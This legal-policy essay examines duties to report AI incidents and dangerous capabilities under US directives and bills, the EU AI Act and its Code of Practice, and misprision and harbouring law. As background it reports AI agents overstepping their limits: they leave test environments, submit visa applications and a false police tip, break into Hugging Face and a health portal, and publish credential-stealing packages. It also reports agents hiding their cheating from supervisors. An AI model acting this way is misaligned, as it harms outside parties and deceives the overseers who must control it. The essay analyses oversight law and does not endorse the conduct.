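To create a fine or a crime, Congress has to pass a statute or an agency has to make a rule under an existing one. An announcement by a president or a task force is not enough. Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act, though the fit is debatable. The task force named no statute, and Curi and colleagues noted that it did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to report. The task force's leaders referred instead to an agreement that Trump had signed with AI companies in September. Trump has called that agreement "morally binding", but that does little to make it enforceable in court.

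The instruction also does not define an incident, set a deadline other than "immediately" or specify which office should receive a report. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, has since taken on the job of building a reporting system. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Because failing to report carries no penalty of its own, the instruction is not a reporting duty in the strict sense.

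A company would still be unwise to ignore the directive. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The people behind it run agencies with power over companies. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public. The commission might have a case against a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. The Pentagon can choose not to buy from a company, and the Commerce Department had already sent Anthropic an order under export-control law in June. In early December, the Justice Department warned that it would prosecute misconduct under existing law, though it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

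Apart from a possible deception case, these powers mostly punish something other than a failure to report. They also depend on officials finding out by other means and being willing to act. Seven weeks after the instruction, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Anthropic made its disclosure before the task force issued the instruction, so the disclosure does not show that the instruction works.

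### Three dates

Philadelphia police called the roughly two-month delay in notifying them of the false tip "unacceptable". Hoefer uses the episode to show that the time before detection and the time between detection and notification both need watching. The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew. The first visa application had gone unnoticed for even longer, since May.

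Every reporting deadline proposed or enacted so far would have started in late September, when Anthropic noticed that its model was contacting the police. California's deadline runs from discovery, and those in both federal bills run from knowledge or reasonable belief. A seven-day limit might have gotten notice to the police a few days sooner, but it would not have shortened the ten weeks Anthropic took to notice the contacts. A company with worse monitoring could have taken a year to notice and still met the deadline.

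A legislature could start the reporting deadline when a company should have known of a dangerous capability, or it could require a minimum level of monitoring. The court in Tarasoff applied a "should have known" standard to therapists, but that standard is harder to enforce against AI developers because their field has not settled what a competent developer would have noticed.

For a dangerous capability, the gap before detection could be even longer. A model acquires the ability during training, but the developer may not run the test that reveals it until months later. Nobody outside the company has any record of an ability that the model has not used, whereas the Philadelphia police had the tip in their own files.

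### The federal definitions

On October 16, a week after the task force's statement, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance on what companies should do when a model misbehaves during training or testing. Its ten practices, all voluntary, include keeping evidence, shutting down the activity and notifying the government.

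The guidance defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, and an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it, so a user who tricks a model into misbehaving has not caused a control incident. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident has the AI system as its source. A model that breaks into another company's network causes both kinds of incident.

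Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, because the model left its practice environment for a live government process. The murder tip is less clearly one. Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms, so the tip would count only if the model had broken an implicit limit, and someone would have to decide whether one spam-filtered message was "significant". The agencies left severity scores for future work.

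A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A near miss usually means that nobody was harmed, but the agencies count an agent's escape from its test environment as a full incident even if it hurts nobody. Their definition is wider than the one in Moran's bill, which covers a near miss only if the developer's own safeguards played no part in stopping it. The wider definition is better for learning because it also shows which safeguards work, but it would produce far more reports if reporting were compulsory.

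Neither definition covers a dangerous capability as such. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen when asked is following instructions. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal reporting hub that would close this gap by accepting reports of AI "hazards", meaning situations likely to cause harm, as well as incidents. The proposal counts dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, as hazards. The government's own plans are less specific. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

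### From threats to safe harbour

By November the administration was trying a gentler approach. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that task force officials at a White House meeting on November 12 recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage companies to disclose more. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the discussion included ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

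Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that a later memo, dated December 7, gives federal agencies a year to encourage companies to share cyber threat information that they have no legal duty to disclose. Under the memo, agencies should review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they report.

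The memo is about cyber threats in general, so it mainly concerns the victims of attacks. An AI developer could perhaps use it to report that its own model had broken into something, but it is hard to see how it would cover a finding about biology. It also offers less protection than a statute could, because an agency can decide not to penalize a company but cannot stop a customer from suing or bind a state attorney general. Congress gave companies that kind of statutory protection for sharing threat data in 2015. Stan reports that it lapsed in January 2026, whereas EconoTimes described the act in November as close to expiring.

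### Threat or leniency

The argument for leniency starts with Hoefer's point that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew and when, is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. A company that expects its report to become evidence will have lawyers write it. The October episode gave other companies another reason for caution. When Anthropic reported its own models' behavior, the task force responded by publicly describing "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. A competitor that found something similar in its logs could reasonably conclude that saying nothing was safer.

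Those who favor penalties can cite GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which notes that news of recent incidents came only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and firms that the companies' agents had breached. It concludes that current regimes do not reliably ensure that anyone reports or investigates incidents. Leniency removes one reason for companies to stay silent but leaves others, such as fear of bad publicity, a delayed release or the loss of a lead over competitors. These reasons are strongest for a dangerous capability, because there is no victim who might disclose it first.

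The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a law can penalize a company for failing to report without penalizing it for what it reports. Under Moran's bill, which tries to do this, a developer that hid a capability could owe $2 million a day. If a developer did report, nobody could use the report as evidence against it in court, and no government could use the information to regulate it or bring an enforcement action. Prosecutors and plaintiffs could still rely on facts they had obtained independently, and Commerce could use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself.

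It is unclear how far the ban on regulating extends. If a company reported that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Commerce could use the report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to public safety, but not to regulate the developer. Ordering the company to delay the release would arguably be both mitigation and regulation. The company would certainly call it regulation, and a court might agree. The immunity for evidence seems justified despite its drawbacks, but Congress would need to state plainly that an agency may act on a danger it has just learned about.

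### The test case under federal law

If Biden's order were still in force and the model had used more than 10^26 operations, the company in the test case would have to include its pathogen results in its next report to Commerce. Today it has no general federal duty to report them. The task force's instruction and the agencies' guidance both concern incidents, and no incident has occurred in this case.

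Moran's bill would require the company to report within seven days if Commerce had designated it. The engineer and the evaluation firm would have no duty of their own, although the company's seven days would start once either of them told it about the finding. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the firm might have to include the finding in an assessment sent directly to the government, but only if it were the company's licensed verification organization and the finding exposed a weakness in the company's safeguards.

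Neither bill would require the unaffiliated researcher to report what she had found. But if she told the developer of the downloadable model, and Commerce had covered that model, Moran's bill would require the developer to pass the information on.

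## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any American law in force toward making companies report what a model can do. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when its model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, even if nothing has gone wrong. The notification need not describe any particular danger. The company must also report serious incidents, but this separate duty applies only after an incident has happened.

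The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. They bind the "provider", the company that offers the model in the EU. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

### The two-week notice

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations (quoted in *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). This is a tenth of California's threshold.

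*Article 52* of the Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the test for high-impact capabilities or "it becomes known that it will be met".

Suppose a company plans to train a model for 60 days on 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 per day. The run will pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations on its fifteenth day and finish at about 4.1 × 10^25, still below California's threshold. If training starts on April 1, the model crosses the EU threshold on April 15, and a two-week notice period counted from then ends on April 29. But if the company committed the chips to this plan on March 1, it arguably knew then that the model would cross the threshold, so its notice was due by March 15, before training began.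 Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the legislators' explanation that companies plan training runs and allocate computing power in advance.

The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the test. For a model above the threshold, an estimate of its training compute could be enough. The Commission may therefore not learn from the notice that the model can help someone grow a pathogen.

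A provider must also notify the Commission of a smaller model if it has high-impact capabilities. Here the duty depends on what the model can do, but the provider has more room to conclude that its model falls short. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has notified it, using criteria such as the model's size, autonomy, results on capability tests and number of business users. Kierans and colleagues found most of these criteria too vague to predict when the Commission would act. A provider whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, though the Commission may reject the argument.

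### Does a serious incident require harm?

*Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents", and possible corrective measures, without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

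1. A person's death or serious harm to someone's health.
2. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
3. A breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights.
4. Serious harm to property or the environment.

One serious injury is enough to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the Act's definition covers only harms, and it suited general-purpose models poorly from the start. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act originally covered only AI systems built for specific purposes. Legislators added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but kept the definition they had written for systems.

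Read literally, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Nobody died, the platform does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence suggests a serious violation of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects.

The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and one of their examples is a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. The institute argues that this example shows a model can be the attacker as well as the target, so the breach was arguably reportable. It adds that EU courts interpret a provision by its purpose as well as its wording, and that the purpose of incident reports is to inform regulators of risks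 they cannot see for themselves. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

Even the Commission's reading requires a breach to have happened. The guidelines are unclear on whether near misses count, and the institute thinks they should if they indicate a material increase in systemic risk. It also wants providers to report material increases in other risks, including biological and chemical ones, and thinks the current text could already cover these if courts read it according to its purpose. Providers might then have to report a newly discovered capability before anyone had used it.

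That last step is hard to reconcile with the text. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares the definition with Recital 110, which describes systemic risk as including "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The legislators could have covered future harm in the definition of an incident, as they did when describing the risks that providers must assess and reduce, but they wrote "leads to". A model that correctly answers a dangerous question in a test has not malfunctioned either, and a court may hesitate to uphold a fine on a company that read the definition literally.

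A duty to report "material increases" in risk would also be as hard to apply as the similar wording in California's law. The institute itself criticizes that wording and prefers a list of observable events for California. Clearer guidance could help, but the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) leaves out Article 55 and covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

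### Models that have not been released

Developers usually look for dangerous capabilities before release, so it matters whether the Act covers unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have raised this exemption against the Commission's inquiries into the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing.

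There are good arguments that the Act applies to some models before they go on sale. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that an exception for models used only inside a company does not extend to those with systemic risk. The institute notes that some scholars believe a company planning to sell a model in the EU must follow the Act while developing it, even though regulators cannot enforce the rules until the launch. Article 52 supports this view because it can require notice before training begins, which would be odd if the Act did not apply to models until they went on sale. None of these arguments clearly covers a model that the company never intends to sell in the EU.

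The Hugging Face breach mainly involved an internal model of that kind, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, 2026, during the incident, was also involved. The institute considers Sol's involvement the more natural trigger. Once that involvement brought the incident under the Act, a report that left out the internal model would have omitted the most relevant information.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. Article 78(5) allows EU regulators to share such information with American ones, so a report to the AI Office could reach American officials even though American law may not have required it. However, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian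 government health portal. The institute suspects that uncertainty about the duty is at least part of the reason.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to requiring reports on capabilities than either article does.

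According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory to the Code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report covers the systemic risks the signatory identified, its analysis of them and its safeguards. Signatories must consider systemic risks including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code also calls for evaluation results for the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have tried to draw out everything it can do. A company therefore could not comply by testing only a version that refuses dangerous requests. But the deadline for the report depends on the release date, so a company that discovers a capability a year before release can wait most of that year to report it.

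The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Less severe incidents have longer deadlines, up to 15 days. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause, which is far more than the short description California requires.

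The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents beyond their own logs. They must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. This partly addresses the problem that a company could meet every reporting deadline simply by failing to notice incidents.

A provider that does not sign the Code of Practice must still obey Articles 52 and 55. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a provider can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate means. It has no two-day or five-day deadline, but it has less certainty about what the AI Office will accept and cannot count on the "increased trust" that the Commission has promised signatories. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

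Neither the Act nor the Code offers a full safe harbour. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission can still investigate what a report reveals. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the AI Office could promise to treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to monitor rather than fine them.

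### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act also gives outside experts a formal way to warn the Commission, through a scientific panel of 60 independent members, most of them academics. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the test for systemic risk.

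The panel can issue an alert on suspicion, a lower standard than any of the reporting duties require, and does not have to wait for an incident. It must identify a contact at the provider and give the facts and its reasons, which can include information it gathered on its own initiative. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 of the 60 must agree. The Commission may then investigate or designate the model as one with systemic risk.

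The panel "may" send a qualified alert, so it has no duty to report, and it faces no penalty if it stays silent. The Commission does not have to act on an alert either. Getting 31 experts to agree could also take time, though the Commission can convene them quickly. It called a special meeting on October 9, 2026, to discuss models escaping control. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* mentions that meeting but no alert.

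### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year of the rules for general-purpose models, the AI Office could not penalize a provider that ignored them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

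The Commission's power to demand information may matter most for dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing a request. Officials can therefore ask what a model can do without first showing that an incident occurred, though they have to know what to ask.

A July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left these powers in place. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. It also called for enough permanent technical staff at the AI Office, which seems a fair concern. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that, before the new powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

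The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins. Constantin adds that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions concern security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

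The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue AI agents. The investigation will test that claim, particularly if either company relies on the research exemption. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

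### The test case under EU law

Suppose the company in the test case plans to sell its new model in the EU. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the company should already have notified the Commission, perhaps before training started, but the notice did not have to mention pathogens. The company's discovery that the model can help a novice is not a serious incident on the ordinary reading of Article 3(49).

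A company that signed the Code must describe the risk in its Model Report before it releases the model. A company that did not sign must still assess and reduce the risk, and answer truthfully if the AI Office asks. A company that abandons the model, or releases it only outside the EU, may never have to send a Model Report.

The engineer and the evaluation firm have no duty to report. The engineer can use the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and the EU's whistleblower directive may offer some protection. But the tool is for reporting possible violations of the Act, and a company that has found a dangerous capability and is working on safeguards has not necessarily violated it.

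The unaffiliated researcher has no duty either, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers flaws in products rather than a model's capabilities. Her best route may be to persuade members of the scientific panel to examine the downloadable model. If a majority agreed that it posed a concrete risk, the Commission could investigate the provider and order it to withdraw the model, though this would not remove copies already downloaded.

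## Misprision and harbouring: duties not to conceal another's crime

The AI laws in force in the United States and the European Union mostly bind companies and leave employees, evaluators and outside researchers free to stay silent. Two much older criminal offences can apply to anybody. Misprision is concealing a serious crime that one knows another person has committed, and harbouring is sheltering or hiding a person wanted for a crime. Both depend on another person's crime, so neither covers a dangerous capability that nobody has misused. They are still the closest the criminal law comes to a general duty not to hide dangerous facts, and courts have had a long time to work out the limits of that duty.

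### The elements of misprision

Before England had professional police, ordinary people were responsible for fighting crime. Anyone who discovered a felony had to raise a "hue and cry" and could be charged with misprision for failing to do so. The first US Congress adopted the offence in 1790, and its substance has hardly changed since. It is now section 4 of Title 18 of the US Code, which sets a maximum of three years in prison (Justia, *Misprision of felony*, 2020).

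In *United States v. Karen Olson* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, listed what prosecutors must prove:

1. Another person committed and completed a federal felony.
2. The defendant had full knowledge of that fact.
3. The defendant failed to notify the authorities.
4. The defendant took affirmative steps to conceal the crime.

Karen Olson, a former Alaska director of a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) agency, had an informal partnership with a man who won a USDA grant for a milk-processing plant. Another businessman, Kyle Beus, had his own grant for an ice cream and cheese factory at the same site. Beus inflated equipment prices in papers he sent to the department and took some of the money for himself. Olson knew that he had leased some of the equipment, including a $50,000 cooling system, but she filed a final report listing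 it as bought. After discovering more of what Beus had done, she told an office assistant that she could send him to jail. A jury convicted Olson of misprision.

On appeal, Olson argued that knowing the facts of Beus's fraud was not enough to convict her. The Ninth Circuit agreed that a defendant must also know that the conduct is a felony, meaning it is punishable by more than a year in prison, but need not know the exact maximum. The court upheld her conviction anyway, because the grant form carried a warning that false statements could bring up to five years in prison and she had seen such warnings many times.

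This requirement was new, and apparently no court had considered it in the 227 years since Congress created the offence, according to *9th Circ. Raises The Bar On Misprision Of A Felony* (Goldsmith, 2017). One of the three judges, Andrew Hurwitz, thought the court should have left the question for a case in which the answer mattered. The ruling binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, but not courts outside the Ninth Circuit.

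The court's model jury instruction, *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)*, which it revised in March 2026, tells jurors that the defendant must have known the conduct was a *federal* felony, although the judges in Olson's case had expressly declined to require that.

### Why silence is not enough

Under the same jury instruction, "mere failure to report a federal felony is not a crime." Prosecutors must also show that the defendant did something to hide the felony. In *United States v. Ciambrone* (1984), a man gave federal agents truthful but incomplete information about a counterfeiting scheme and wanted money for the rest. The Ninth Circuit reversed his conviction because holding back part of the truth did not amount to concealing the crime.

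*United States v. Sullivan* (2025) shows what can count as concealment. Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when two hackers copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers and demanded payment. Uber paid them $100,000 through a program meant to reward researchers for reporting flaws, and the hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Sullivan hid the breach from the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating Uber's security at the time. A jury convicted him of obstruction and misprision, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions. It rejected his argument that the agreements had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact.

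Sullivan's case is a warning for AI companies, which also pay outsiders to find flaws and ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Such an agreement is normally lawful, but it becomes evidence of concealment when the people who draft it know a felony has occurred and use the agreement to disguise it.

Prosecutors seldom bring the charge. The *Misprision of felony* page from TRAC, a research service that tracks federal cases, lists one prosecution and two convictions in October 2025. A finder's risk of prosecution is therefore low, even when all four elements are present.

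### Harbouring

Section 1071 of Title 18 makes it a crime to harbour or conceal someone so as to prevent his arrest, knowing that a federal warrant has been issued for him. The maximum sentence is five years if the warrant is for a felony. In *United States v. Foy* (1969), the Seventh Circuit explained that the statute forbids obstructing an arrest but does not require a person who merely knows where a fugitive is to reveal it.

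Section 2339, on harbouring terrorists, is broader. It requires no warrant, and it covers hiding a person who is "about to commit" one of a list of offences, as well as one who already has. The list includes crimes involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The section also requires less certainty, since the harbourer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed or is about to commit a listed offence. The maximum sentence is ten years.

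A developer that hides a model from inspectors does not commit harbouring under either section, because both concern hiding a "person" and a model is not one. A company could in principle harbour a user, for instance by giving a fugitive a place to stay. Leaving his account open would be a weak basis for a charge, because the company would need to have done something to hide him.

### The British alternative

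English law used to punish silence alone. In *Sykes v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1962), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that misprision did not require active concealment. One of the judges limited the offence to crimes so serious that an ordinary law-abiding person would realize he ought to tell the police, to avoid absurd results such as prosecuting someone for not reporting boys who stole apples. The Ninth Circuit quoted this passage in Olson's case. In 1967, Parliament abolished the distinction between felonies and lesser crimes in England and Wales, which ended the offence of misprision of felony. The narrower offence that replaced it covers people who accept payment to keep quiet about a crime. Northern Ireland kept a general duty to report serious offences.

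Parliament has again made it a crime to withhold information about terrorism. It left a similar older offence out of the Terrorism Act 2000, then added section 38B to the act in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The section applies to a person who has information that he knows or believes might be of material assistance in preventing another person from committing an act of terrorism, or in catching or convicting someone for a terrorist offence. He must tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable or face up to ten years in prison, unless he can prove that he had a reasonable excuse.

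| | Misprision (US) | Section 38B (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anyone | Anyone |
| Trigger | A federal felony that someone has committed | Information that might help prevent terrorism or catch a terrorist |
| Certainty | Knowledge of the crime and, in the Ninth Circuit, that it is a felony | Knowledge or belief |
| Recipient | A judge or other federal authority | The police |
| Is silence enough? | No, the person must also conceal the crime | Yes |
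| Maximum sentence | 3 years | 10 years |

Section 38B imposes a full duty to report, and it applies even before an attack has happened, which makes it a better starting point for AI than misprision. But Parliament confined it to terrorism, which British law defines as the use or threat of certain serious actions to influence a government or intimidate the public, for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. This definition doesn't cover a person who plans to poison his coworkers over a private grudge.

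### Three sets of facts

In the test case, nobody has misused the model or committed a felony, so the first of misprision's four elements is missing and there is no misprision. The engineer could delete the results without committing misprision, although she might commit a different crime if she did it to obstruct a federal investigation. The company's confidentiality agreement with the evaluation firm does not conceal a crime. The unaffiliated researcher may also say nothing about the downloadable model.

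In Britain, section 38B refers to an act of terrorism "by another person", and the test case has no such person, even as a suspect. A prosecutor could try a bolder argument, that knowing which models can help make a pathogen "might" help the police prevent terrorism. But if a general danger were enough, the section would also require chemists and locksmiths to report much of what they know.

The second set of facts is harder. Suppose a model breaks into an outside company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. A model cannot be a defendant, and some states want to ensure that it never gains legal standing. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes a Washington bill that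 would deny legal status to AI, using definitions copied from a Utah law.

The question is therefore whether any human intended the break-in. An engineer who runs a model against practice targets in what she believes is a closed environment does not intend it to enter a stranger's network. Carelessness in building that environment may lead to a lawsuit, but it is not intentional access. But if she notices the model inside the stranger's network and lets it continue because the results are interesting, a prosecutor could argue that she has adopted the intrusion as her own.

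Even then, the break-in must be a felony. Unauthorized access to obtain information is only a misdemeanor unless it has an aggravating feature, such as financial gain or information worth more than $5,000. A colleague would commit misprision only if he knew all this and helped to hide it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, but this does not count as concealment because it was not a human act.

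Suppose that staff reviewing flagged conversations learn that a user is planning an attack with a biological weapon. The federal ban on biological weapons covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, so the user may have committed a felony before anyone falls ill. If he and a friend have agreed to make a toxin and use it as a weapon, for example, they have already committed conspiracy. Staff who know this and erase the conversations to hide them from the police could be guilty of misprision. If they only close his account and tell no one, they have probably committed no federal crime. A federal privacy statute allows but does not require a company to give the government a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

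In Britain, the same staff could go to prison for staying silent if the user had an ideological cause. Section 38B would require them to report the user and his plan if they believed their information might help to stop him, even if they did not know whether he had completed any crime. The police might learn only incidentally that the model had given him good advice, and the company would have no duty under the section to tell them that the model would give the next user the same advice.

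### What an offence for AI would need

An equivalent offence for AI would have to be based on some fact other than an underlying crime. A legislature could list particular capabilities, such as effective help for a novice with a listed pathogen, and make it an offence to conceal them. It would also have to choose between the American approach, which punishes only active concealment, and the British one, which punishes silence.

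The American approach is easier to justify. Falsifying a test result, deleting logs or giving inspectors a weakened version of a model is deliberate deception, and a person can avoid it without deciding whether a finding is serious enough to report. Lying to a federal agency about a matter within its authority is already a crime, and California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a company can keep quiet about a capability without lying, so the government would not learn much from an offence of active concealment alone.

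Congress has passed a reporting law that is a closer precedent for AI companies than section 38B. It requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they actually know of it, and fines them for knowingly failing to. The duty applies to the service rather than each of its employees, and does not require the service to search for the material. A similar duty for AI companies would avoid many of the problems of a criminal law that binds everyone, though a company that ran few tests would have little to report.

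Congress could also make the capability itself illegal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to do this on September 23, 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would ban systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on models trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had staff and rules. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would also prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research.

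*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their plan, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or try to circumvent the bans and pauses, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It lists no penalty for concealing or failing to report a dangerous capability. Instead, a new department would monitor frontier systems for such capabilities throughout their development. "Circumvent" might cover a company that hid a model from the department, but probably not an employee who simply kept quiet.

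The bill would, however, extend misprision to AI without mentioning the offence. If possessing a model with a banned trait carried a sentence of more than a year, it would be a federal felony, and anyone who knew of it and helped to conceal it could face up to three years in prison under the 1790 offence. An engineer who relabeled test results before an inspection would be at risk of prosecution. This is unlikely to happen soon, since the bill reportedly has little chance of passing Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

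### Vagueness, informers and self-incrimination

Critics can fairly object that people would not know what a concealment offence covered. Everyone understands that murder is a serious crime, but experts disagree about how much help from a model is dangerous. For example, Reason reports that the Sanders-Casar bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It also points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research. On that description, most engineers at a leading AI company would already know of a banned system.

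A strict knowledge requirement is a partial answer. Under the rule in Olson's case, an engineer who honestly believed that a model fell outside the ban would not be guilty of misprision. But this rule also makes the offence hard to prove and gives people a reason not to look too closely. A short list of capabilities, each tied to a specified test, would be fairer to defendants and easier to enforce, though it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to list.

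A second objection is that such laws turn colleagues into informers. In *Marbury v. Brooks* (1822), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a law punishing every failure to report a crime would be "too harsh for man". Later American commentators urged Congress to abolish misprision because modern police had made it unnecessary. That argument is weaker for AI because a robbery has a victim who can call the police, whereas often only a company's own staff can see what an unreleased model can do.

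A personal duty to report could still seriously harm a research team. If every engineer who saw a worrying result risked prison for not reporting it, managers would have a reason to show results to fewer people, and engineers to avoid writing down their doubts. The team might then find fewer dangers. A law that required the company to report, and only forbade individuals to conceal, would avoid most of this harm.

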